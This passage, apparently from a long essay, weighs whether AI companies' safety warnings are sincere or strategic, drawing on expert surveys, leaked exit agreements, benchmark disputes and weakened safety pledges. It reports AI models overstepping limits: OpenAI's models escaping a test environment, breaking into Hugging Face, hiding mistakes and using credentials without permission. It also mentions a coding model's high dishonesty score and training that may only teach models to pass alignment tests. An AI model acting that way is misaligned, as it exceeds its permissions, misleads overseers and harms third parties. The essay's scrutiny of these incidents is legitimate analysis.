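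David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, made the best-known version of this accusation in October 2025. After Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the technology, Sacks replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that hurt startups. A month later, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to attack other organisations, and a US senator called for urgent regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He argued that they were using dubious studies to get open models, which anyone can download and run, regulated out of existence.

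Sacks and LeCun had interests too. Sacks has spent years investing in technology startups, and Meta, where LeCun worked, had built its AI strategy around releasing open models. Having such interests doesn't make either their views or Anthropic's warnings wrong.

By September 2026 the critics could point to a clearer commercial motive. The journalist Judd Legum (2026) notes in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* that the leading American companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, while Chinese firms released models with many of the same abilities at a fraction of the cost. He quotes the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who thought Anthropic and OpenAI were "in a panic mode" because their opportunity was shrinking just before they planned to go public. McNamee suspected that they wanted the government to ban competing open models in the name of safety. Reason's *The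 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that, regardless of anyone's intentions, the fear of superintelligence is already leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands.

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how such an outcome can arise without a plot. Baptists argued for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from the same laws because the legal shops had to close. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in 2023, casting people who sincerely fear the technology as Baptists and executives who would profit from regulation as bootleggers, though a single company can employ both.

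Amodei answered Sacks that Anthropic had supported an exemption in California's new AI law for companies with annual revenue below $500 million. That is a good reply to the charge of hurting startups, since a company trying to crush small rivals would be unlikely to support exempting them. It doesn't answer McNamee, because the competitors he had in mind include large Chinese firms. Amodei's September proposals could also make an economist suspicious. Legum reports that Amodei wants the top companies to coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and in most industries an agreement among the leading firms to hold back would be called a cartel.

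The theory explains the industry as a whole less well. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict AI regulation. His funding is evidence against a secret agreement among the leading companies to seek such regulation.

### Warning while building

Much of the suspicion comes from the gap between what the companies say and what they do. In his September essay, Amodei warned that AI might be able to seize control of the whole internet in six to twelve months. Legum called his proposed remedies "relatively toothless" and found no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. The most concrete proposal was that companies give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, though Legum thought it was unclear what that would mean in practice.

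Elon Musk's company SpaceX sells computing power to Anthropic and also competes with it. Musk called Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic part of a "psy op" (psychological operation) and said it seemed like a setup. Within about a week, he had also roughly agreed that AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction and endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. If Musk was right both times, the alleged operation was spreading a true warning.

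In August 2026, Amodei attributed the public's doubts to a decades-long loss of faith in large institutions. That is probably part of the cause, but it can't be all of it. Morning Consult found AI to be among the most distrusted kinds of business, and the less distrusted kinds faced the same loss of faith. Something about AI in particular seems to add to the distrust, possibly the behaviour Legum describes.

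The gap does not show that the warnings are insincere, because people who fear a technology may still build it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks they should not: "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." But someone who believes that others will build dangerous AI anyway may want to get there first and handle it more carefully. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes a version of this plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026): the well-meaning companies accelerate as fast as they can, use their lead to make the system safe, and release it at the last possible moment before less careful rivals catch up.

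Buterin compares this with an openly domineering plan to win the AI race for America, and concludes that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing". Fast development is therefore poor evidence about whether a company is sincere, because a frightened company and a greedy one would both do it. His point also means that sincerity matters less than the companies' defenders suppose, since someone living near the laboratory faces much the same danger either way.

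### Whether outside experts are as worried

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest rebuttal of all these accusations in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), where he calls them "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders voiced the same fears before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

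Alexander relies on a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers for outside expert opinion, and he describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation. He reports that over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity or permanently stripping it of power, and that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the survey's size and that the respondents had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times since 2016.

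Alexander's figure for extinction is somewhat higher than the project found a year earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, though many of these optimists also considered disaster a serious possibility.

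People who already fear AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the project tried to prevent this in 2023. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could find who had published at any of six venues, and offered payment. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Fifteen percent took part. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% on most versions of the question. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the result did not come from people who were already preoccupied with the risk.

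The 2016 round of the AI Impacts survey is better evidence against a corporate plot than anything Alexander cites from 2024. Researchers' median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 5% then too, when OpenAI was less than a year old and Anthropic did not exist, so the companies' recent publicity can't have caused that fear.

These numbers are still poor forecasts. AI Impacts acknowledges that experts' answers change inconsistently with the wording of the question. In one study by other researchers, people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that this effect would hold up widely, because it knows of only one such result. Alexander's argument hardly depends on whether 5% is accurate, since he only needs to show that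 people with no stake in the companies are worried.

But he overstates how similar the worries are. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%, while the survey question has no deadline and includes outcomes in which humanity survives but loses control. A researcher could answer 10% to that question and still think Hubinger is far too pessimistic.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar split among 111 AI experts. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Average agreement that the risks are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), was 3.27 among academics, 3.57 among people in industry and 1.57 among AI safety researchers. People in industry were therefore no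 more alarmed than academics, as Alexander would predict. Working for an AI company seemed to matter much less than specializing in safety, but the sample included only about 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers, most of the latter from one fellowship.

Some unaffiliated experts aren't worried about superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport dismisses the idea in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, but still accuses the leading companies of "reckless experiments". His argument supports criticism of the companies' conduct but not their warnings.

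### Shared friends and funders

Alexander also names individuals who gave up jobs or money to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak about its dangers, and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio began warning about them the same year. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit research group and later put the chance of disaster soon after human-level AI at "50/50".

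The departures are good evidence that these people meant what they said, but weaker evidence that they reached the same conclusion independently. Alexander's essay quotes Amodei describing OpenAI's safety team in 2017 as himself and Christiano, who had written a paper together. When Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety research, gave OpenAI $30 million that year, it disclosed that both men were also its technical advisers. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, later invested in Anthropic. AI Impacts has also received Open Philanthropy grants, though its *FAQ* argues that it has little reason to please funders because money for such surveys has been easy to find.

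Members of a small group who advise, fund and hire one another can share a mistake without anyone lying. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that debate about AI safety took place for years "largely" behind closed doors, among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach. People who join such debates are also unusual to begin with. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a Harvard event on the subject, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50%, ten times the median in the 2023 survey of researchers.

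This objection applies much more strongly to Alexander's list of names than to the AI Impacts survey he cites. Most of the thousands of researchers who answered the survey had no particular interest in the subject and are unlikely to have met Amodei. Hinton and Bengio had established their reputations decades before AI safety had funders. So the charge that outsiders are just repeating the companies' concern fails, but it's fair to treat Christiano and Amodei as not fully independent of each other.

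### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander's second-best evidence is a 62-page transcript dated 27 October 2013. In it Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, talks with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long warned that AI could destroy humanity, about strategy for surviving superintelligence. By 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI, and he told a podcast that companies might neglect safety in an "arms race" and that he hoped they could be made to cooperate.

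Altman has a similar record. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Either man's fear was probably not invented to sell a product that would not exist for years.

The early record can't rule out calculation in today's warnings, because a company's leaders may hold a belief for a decade and still time its announcement strategically. The fear was also useful from the start, since OpenAI presented itself to donors and recruits as the safe alternative to Google. The record is better evidence that Amodei sincerely feared the danger than that he chose the right remedy. In 2017 he wanted the companies to cooperate, but four years later he co-founded another competitor. He may have had good reasons, but people tend to believe that the world needs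 whatever they are building, and that bias can produce sincere beliefs.

The New Yorker's account of OpenAI in 2017, which Alexander quotes, describes both safety and commercial motives within the company. Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei had hired as an adviser, told executives that the company might avert a "catastrophic" arms race by forming a coalition of laboratories. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to the questions "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" An outsider who asks whether "the company" was sincere about safety would need to specify whether they mean Hedley or Brockman.

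### Whether a plot would be foolish

Alexander's remaining argument is that these plots would be too stupid for the companies to attempt. It has a good deal in its favour, since warnings of extinction frighten investors, give staff a reason to resign, and invite rules that no company can control once legislators start drafting them. Trump made a similar point when he asked why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His adviser Sacks theorised that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit from it, so he and Trump can't both be right about what the rules would do.

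How well safety warnings serve a company's interests depends on which rules result. A ban on all advanced AI would ruin Anthropic, but an expensive licence that only a few companies could obtain might benefit it. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the US Senate an agency that would license the most powerful systems. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". This reversal is hard to explain either as a plot or as a sincere response to extreme danger, because OpenAI had by then grown rich enough to benefit most from licensing, and Altman had not said that the danger had passed.

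Executives also sometimes misjudge how much a warning will hurt their company. So the argument makes a carefully planned conspiracy unlikely, but it can't rule out a clumsy attempt to profit from a fear the executives really have.

### The campaign against the warnings

On 14 September 2026 Trump published six posts about AI. He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "HOAX", called himself "the Hoax Buster", and said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. After Coxon's resignation, Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming election and the threat from open-source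 AI.

People with quite different politics voiced similar suspicions. Torres (2026), a critic of the philosophies popular among AI researchers, described in *AI Safety, Explained* "what appears to be a coordinated effort" by followers of those philosophies to publicise the resignation. But campaigners ordinarily coordinate publicity, and this is evidence of deceit only if they don't believe their message.

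Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, investigated the accusers. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the case against AI safety, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult". Many AI safety researchers belong to this movement, which uses calculation to decide how to do good. Others linked AI safety to the "woke left" or criticised the evaluator METR. All nine became much more common just after Coxon's resignation.

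Johnston concludes that an overlapping network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives started and spread much of the backlash. He names Leading the Future, the *All-In* podcast and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the political groups. He also found many posts by people with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as hype.

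The analysis is good evidence that people with money at stake were promoting the "psyop" story, but much weaker evidence that they were directing it. Johnston chose accounts because they were active in the backlash, so his collection can't show what share of all critics had industry ties. A sudden rise in posts after the biggest AI story of the year would also be expected if hundreds of annoyed people reacted separately. To show coordination, he would need evidence such as shared drafts or instructions, or payments for particular posts. The Daily Wire's case against Coxon's supporters has much the same weakness.

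Johnston has a stake in the answer. He founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, and OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025 during its legal fight with Musk. He concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting the case for AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Even if his account of the backlash is entirely correct, it does not refute the original accusation, because an investor who would lose money from regulation can still be right that Anthropic would gain from it.

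### Telling strategy from sincere belief

Private statements are probably the best evidence of whether the warnings are a corporate strategy. If the warnings are advertising, executives should sound more frightened in public than among themselves. The tobacco companies' files were damning because they showed executives admitting in private what the companies denied in public. Coxon reported that AI executives sound calmer in public than in private, but he is one witness and had worked at only two of the companies. Emails and board papers disclosed in lawsuits could confirm or refute his account.

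Sacrifices made for safety are informative about a company's motives when they bring no publicity. A company that announces it is withholding a dangerous model loses some sales but gains a reputation for having built something powerful, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it acted for safety or for publicity. If records later showed that a company had shelved a profitable model without telling anyone, a desire for publicity would not explain the decision.

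People can test the capture theory sooner, using lobbying records and the texts of bills. If McNamee is right, Anthropic and OpenAI will press for restrictions on open models even where their own closed models pose the same danger, and will resist rules that burden them more than their rivals. A company that mainly fears the technology should accept a rule that slows the most advanced developers while letting others catch up until their models are equally dangerous. Amodei could commit to this in advance by naming a limit he would support even if it applied to Anthropic first.

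## The case that developers' own record justifies distrust

A person can discount AI developers' safety claims without suspecting a plot. A company earns more if customers and regulators think its systems are fit to release, and several companies have already misled people or dropped commitments that became expensive. On this view, ordinary commercial interest explains the conduct, and people who trust the companies less are learning from experience. How much to discount the claims depends on what the companies did in particular cases and how they responded when it became public.

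### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI could take back shares that employees had already earned if they left without promising never to disparage the company. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and never would. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Four days later, Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on this, according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured…* (2024). Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity, and these contained near-arbitrary powers to take shares back or block their sale. OpenAI had also told one departing employee that not signing the promise "could impact your equity". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised to staff for wording OpenAI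 had used since 2019. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise and removed it from its exit paperwork, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read the papers. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Fortune (2025) notes that Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and no judge had tested his allegation. But if Altman was telling the truth, he was unaware of a threat that his company had been making to its staff for five years.

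The agreements affected safety claims because former employees are among the few outsiders who know how a company tests its models. As long as they stood to lose their shares by speaking, the public couldn't take their silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### Flattering test scores

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The problems were unpublished, so a model could not have seen the answers in training. Existing models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved just over 25%, as Fortune (2025) reports. On the same day, Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support.

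A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark's problems had not known OpenAI was paying for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to nearly all the solutions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a comment on the LessWrong post and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. He also cited, as a safeguard, a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, but Epoch's lead mathematician said Epoch was still developing that set.

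The problem with OpenAI's FrontierMath score was that readers took it for an independent measurement when OpenAI owned the test. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the answers, and the lead mathematician thought the score was genuine. FrontierMath measures ability rather than safety, but judgements about how dangerous a model is depend on the same kind of measurement.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. LMArena is a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers found that the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. Meta had tuned the leaderboard version for conversation. The company answered that it experiments with all kinds of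 versions, and it had labelled the entry "Experimental". LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of LMArena's data, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the platform shortly before the release. When a company tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score reflects luck as well as quality. Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he had barely been involved with Meta's language models for years and was leaving on bad terms, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. Still, his account is consistent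 with what outsiders had already found.

### Safety rules that companies wrote for themselves

Under a safety framework, a company sets a limit for its model, tests the model against it and decides whether it has complied. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for Johnston's Midas Project, describes several cases in which this went badly.

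Elon Musk's company xAI published a full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The framework barred the release of any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. The next xAI model in Gallagher's account had a rate of 49%.

Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked about evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers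 that users had been using a new model for seven days before Google published its evaluations. The timing fits that inference but doesn't prove it.

OpenAI's dispute in the same month was about what its own rules meant. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI wrote that this was the first model it was treating as "High" risk for cybersecurity and that it was "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project objected that one of the required safeguards, protection against the model itself acting deceptively, was missing. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require that protection only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that this model couldn't, but acknowledged that it had no definitive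 way to measure the ability.

The question returned in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. In its framework, OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" of any model that reached the top risk level, "Critical", until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) quotes several critics who thought the models had reached that level. OpenAI did not say whether it agreed, and promised a technical report instead. Johnston himself conceded that the definition of "Critical" leaves room for dispute, because it requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels". The July models' days of independent activity show how quickly an exemption that a company grants itself can become outdated. They don't show that OpenAI was wrong in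 February, because the July models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex.

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

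Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a more revealing reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgement as a result. But a developer under that pressure is more likely to call a dangerous system safe, even if everyone involved is trying to be honest, so its reassurances are weaker evidence of safety.

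The accusations about lobbying go further than the evidence for them. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It* accuses AI companies of "massive lobbying spending" and of setting up phony coalitions, but gives no amounts and names no coalition. OpenAI did lobby against California's AI safety law, SB 53, in 2025, then said in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach, that the law should go further. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who suspected that stricter rules might also hold back competitors. A company may oppose a bill openly and in good faith, so this is weaker evidence of dishonesty than Meta's leaderboard entry.

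### Two scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford University, gives a broader picture of the industry's openness than individual cases can. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their main model, its risks and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports an average score of 40 across thirteen companies, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall reflects new questions and newly included companies, such as xAI. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14, and according to Stanford HAI, both disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their precautions.

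IBM scored 95 out of 100 for transparency in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), so near-complete disclosure is possible, though IBM doesn't compete to build the most powerful models and has less to lose by disclosing. Seven companies submitted their own information, and the researchers compiled it for the other six, including Anthropic.

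The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practice more broadly. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that each expert could weigh as they saw fit. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

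| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Information sharing | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

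The index also reports that Anthropic was not alone in retreating: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled pledges to pause too.

These grades are partly opinions about what companies ought to do. A company's mark for information sharing depends in part on whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence, so a fully candid company can lose marks for disagreeing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the graders are prominent advocates on AI risk. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models for anyone to modify.

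Neither scorecard can detect lies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful, so a company with thorough but false documents would score as well as an honest one.

### How the tobacco conspiracy came to light

The American tobacco industry is an example of stronger evidence. In December 1953, after research had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the main companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It denied that there was proof of a link and promised to fund research. Some of the companies later came to know privately that the denial was false. In 1963 the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson called nicotine "an addictive drug" in a memo. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies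 told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The tobacco companies' internal documents proved the conspiracy. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, copied thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's files, and the copies reached journalists and scientists in 1994. Minnesota's lawsuit against the industry then forced the companies to hand over tens of millions of pages, which became public in 1998. The US government sued the following year under a law written for organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Kessler set out the deception in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages that quoted the companies' files at length. An appeals court upheld her main findings in 2009.

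People could find out that smoking was dangerous before those files became public. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence in Britain in 1950, and the US Surgeon General declared smoking a cause of lung cancer in 1964. By then, a smoker could reject the industry's reassurances without knowing about any secret agreement. Researchers could count deaths among smokers without the companies' permission, but nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model unless the company allows it.

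None of the AI cases involves competitors agreeing to hide a danger. If such an agreement exists, lawsuits are a likely way to find it, and several began in 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a suit that a former employee brought in June. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) describes an October suit in which eight state attorneys general alleged that OpenAI had deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety. In November four advocacy groups sued five developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, among other things, that OpenAI took days to notice the Hugging Face breach. These are accusations, and for now the suits are useful mainly because courts can order companies to produce records.

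### Whether to judge conspiracy theories one by one

Since some conspiracy theories about companies are true, philosophers have argued over whether people should distrust such theories in general. Charles Pigden argued in *Popper Revisited* (1995) that they should not, because history is full of conspiracies and anyone who refused on principle to believe in them would have to give up much of what historians know. M R. X. Dentith, in *The Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* (2014), likewise holds that people should not reject a theory before looking at the evidence just because it involves a conspiracy. David Coady compares the phrase "conspiracy theory" to the medieval charge of heresy, saying that both help to silence people who question official accounts.

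Quassim Cassam takes the opposite view in *Conspiracy Theories* (2019). He agrees that conspiracies happen, but says that people normally use "conspiracy theory" to mean a speculative, amateurish theory that contradicts the obvious explanation because it is obvious, not a historian's account of Watergate. Cassam thinks such theories are very unlikely to be true and work mainly as political propaganda, so it is reasonable to distrust them as a class.

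Much of this dispute is about definitions, since Cassam excludes the well-supported cases that Pigden relies on. The dispute still matters in practice, because someone has to decide which kind of theory a new suspicion is before the evidence is in. In November 2024, an AI company secretly owned the "independent" mathematics test that its next model would excel at. Claiming this at the time would have sounded like the kind of theory Cassam has in mind, yet a few questions about funding would have been enough to test it.

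In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), Brian Keeley suggested a way to tell which suspicions are going wrong. He argued that as years pass without proof, believers have to explain its absence by adding more people to the plot. Eventually they must distrust so many people and institutions that they have little reason left to believe anything, including the reports on which they built the theory. The tobacco case required distrust of only a few companies and the lawyers, publicists and researchers they paid, while public health officials and most scientists were on the other side.

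The suspicion that OpenAI was using shares to silence former staff also involved only one company, and documents settled it within days. The theory that AI companies invented the danger of extinction has to keep adding conspirators to account for the researchers who already shared that fear in 2016 and the employees who left to criticise the companies. Keeley's test is fallible, because wide distrust may be correct in a thoroughly corrupt country, but it is a reason to ask for more evidence each time a theory adds a conspirator.

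### How far the record reaches

Defenders of the companies can object that critics have collected only the bad cases. The Midas Project looks for broken promises, and nobody tracks kept promises as carefully. This is a fair objection to any estimate of how often developers mislead people, but the sample also leaves out cases that remain hidden. Leaked documents, an aggrieved contractor and sharp-eyed testers exposed the first three cases, and similar conduct at other companies may have gone undetected.

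The record also shows signs of good faith. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach itself, and in September 2026 it introduced a formal process for publicly reporting worrying behaviour by its models (International Business Times, *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission*, 2026). Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run of one kind in August after researchers rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical", which cut off some business customers in the middle of their work. If that report, from a minor news site, is accurate, the company kept an expensive promise a month after critics accused it of ignoring one.

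Anthropic's defenders can add that it announced the policy change openly. It keeps every version of the policy on its website, mostly with marked-up comparisons, though it lists none for version 3.0. In O'Neill's terms, Anthropic was honest about the change, which answers a charge of deception. But it was unreliable, because its pledge to pause was supposed to hold when competition made pausing expensive, and it didn't. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

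The record therefore justifies trusting some statements less than others, even from the same company. A voluntary promise about what a developer will do when safety becomes expensive now deserves little weight, because four leading companies have weakened such promises. A high test score deserves less weight if the company owns the test or chose which version of the model to enter. A company's admission that its models broke into another firm deserves much more weight, since the company had little to gain by inventing it.

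A developer's reassurance deserves the least trust when a different answer would have delayed a product. In the earlier worked example, a candid developer would call an unsafe system safe 20% of the time, and its reassurance raised a listener's belief in safety from 0.50 to 0.82. Suppose the pressure that Karnofsky described raises that error rate to 50% when a launch depends on the result. The same reassurance would then raise belief only to 0.64. For a routine update with no launch at stake, the listener could still use 0.82.

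## The case for publishing evidence instead of asking for trust

A developer that few people trust can publish the evidence behind a safety claim and let others judge it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that investigators should routinely do this for claims about whether humans could lose control of AI. Cotra works at the evaluator METR and spent part of the summer at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach.

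Cotra thinks AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training improved a model's behaviour or just taught it to do well on the tests. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. An auditor would therefore have little to check. She wants investigators to produce evidence first, as scientists do, by working out what might go wrong and looking for ways to test it.

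She calls her standard evidence transparency: publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind a conclusion. She expects it to help competing companies learn from one another, because law and rivalry make it hard for them to share details privately and their public reports have too little detail to copy from. It would also let scientists outside the companies help set safety standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company staff from fast development, so they would probably accept less risk for the sake of speed. Finally, readers could judge the evaluators. A company can easily find a friendly evaluator to announce that all is well, but if the evaluator has to publish the evidence, readers may see that it doesn't support the conclusion.

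The last benefit matters most for conspiratorial distrust. In the earlier worked example, a listener who thought the evaluator would join in any deceit gained almost nothing from its agreement, because the listener had no other evidence. Published evidence gives such a listener something to examine. But Cotra concedes that outside scientists will generally still have to trust that evaluators like METR are not lying. Published evidence lets readers check an evaluator's judgement much more easily than its honesty, since a dishonest evaluator could publish a full set of invented data.

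### Verifiable claims

The idea goes back at least to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). Miles Brundage and his co-author Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were then working at OpenAI. AI companies were publishing ethical principles at the time, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. The report proposed that developers instead make "verifiable claims", which are falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and argument. It pointed out that airline passengers trust the technology, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not aircraft makers' publicity about safety.

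Brundage and his co-authors listed tools that could do the same for AI. Some were institutional, such as outside audits and rewards for people who find flaws. Others were technical, such as secure chips and detailed logs of how a company built a system. They also acknowledged that some important claims can't be verified at all.

### What METR published about the Hugging Face breach

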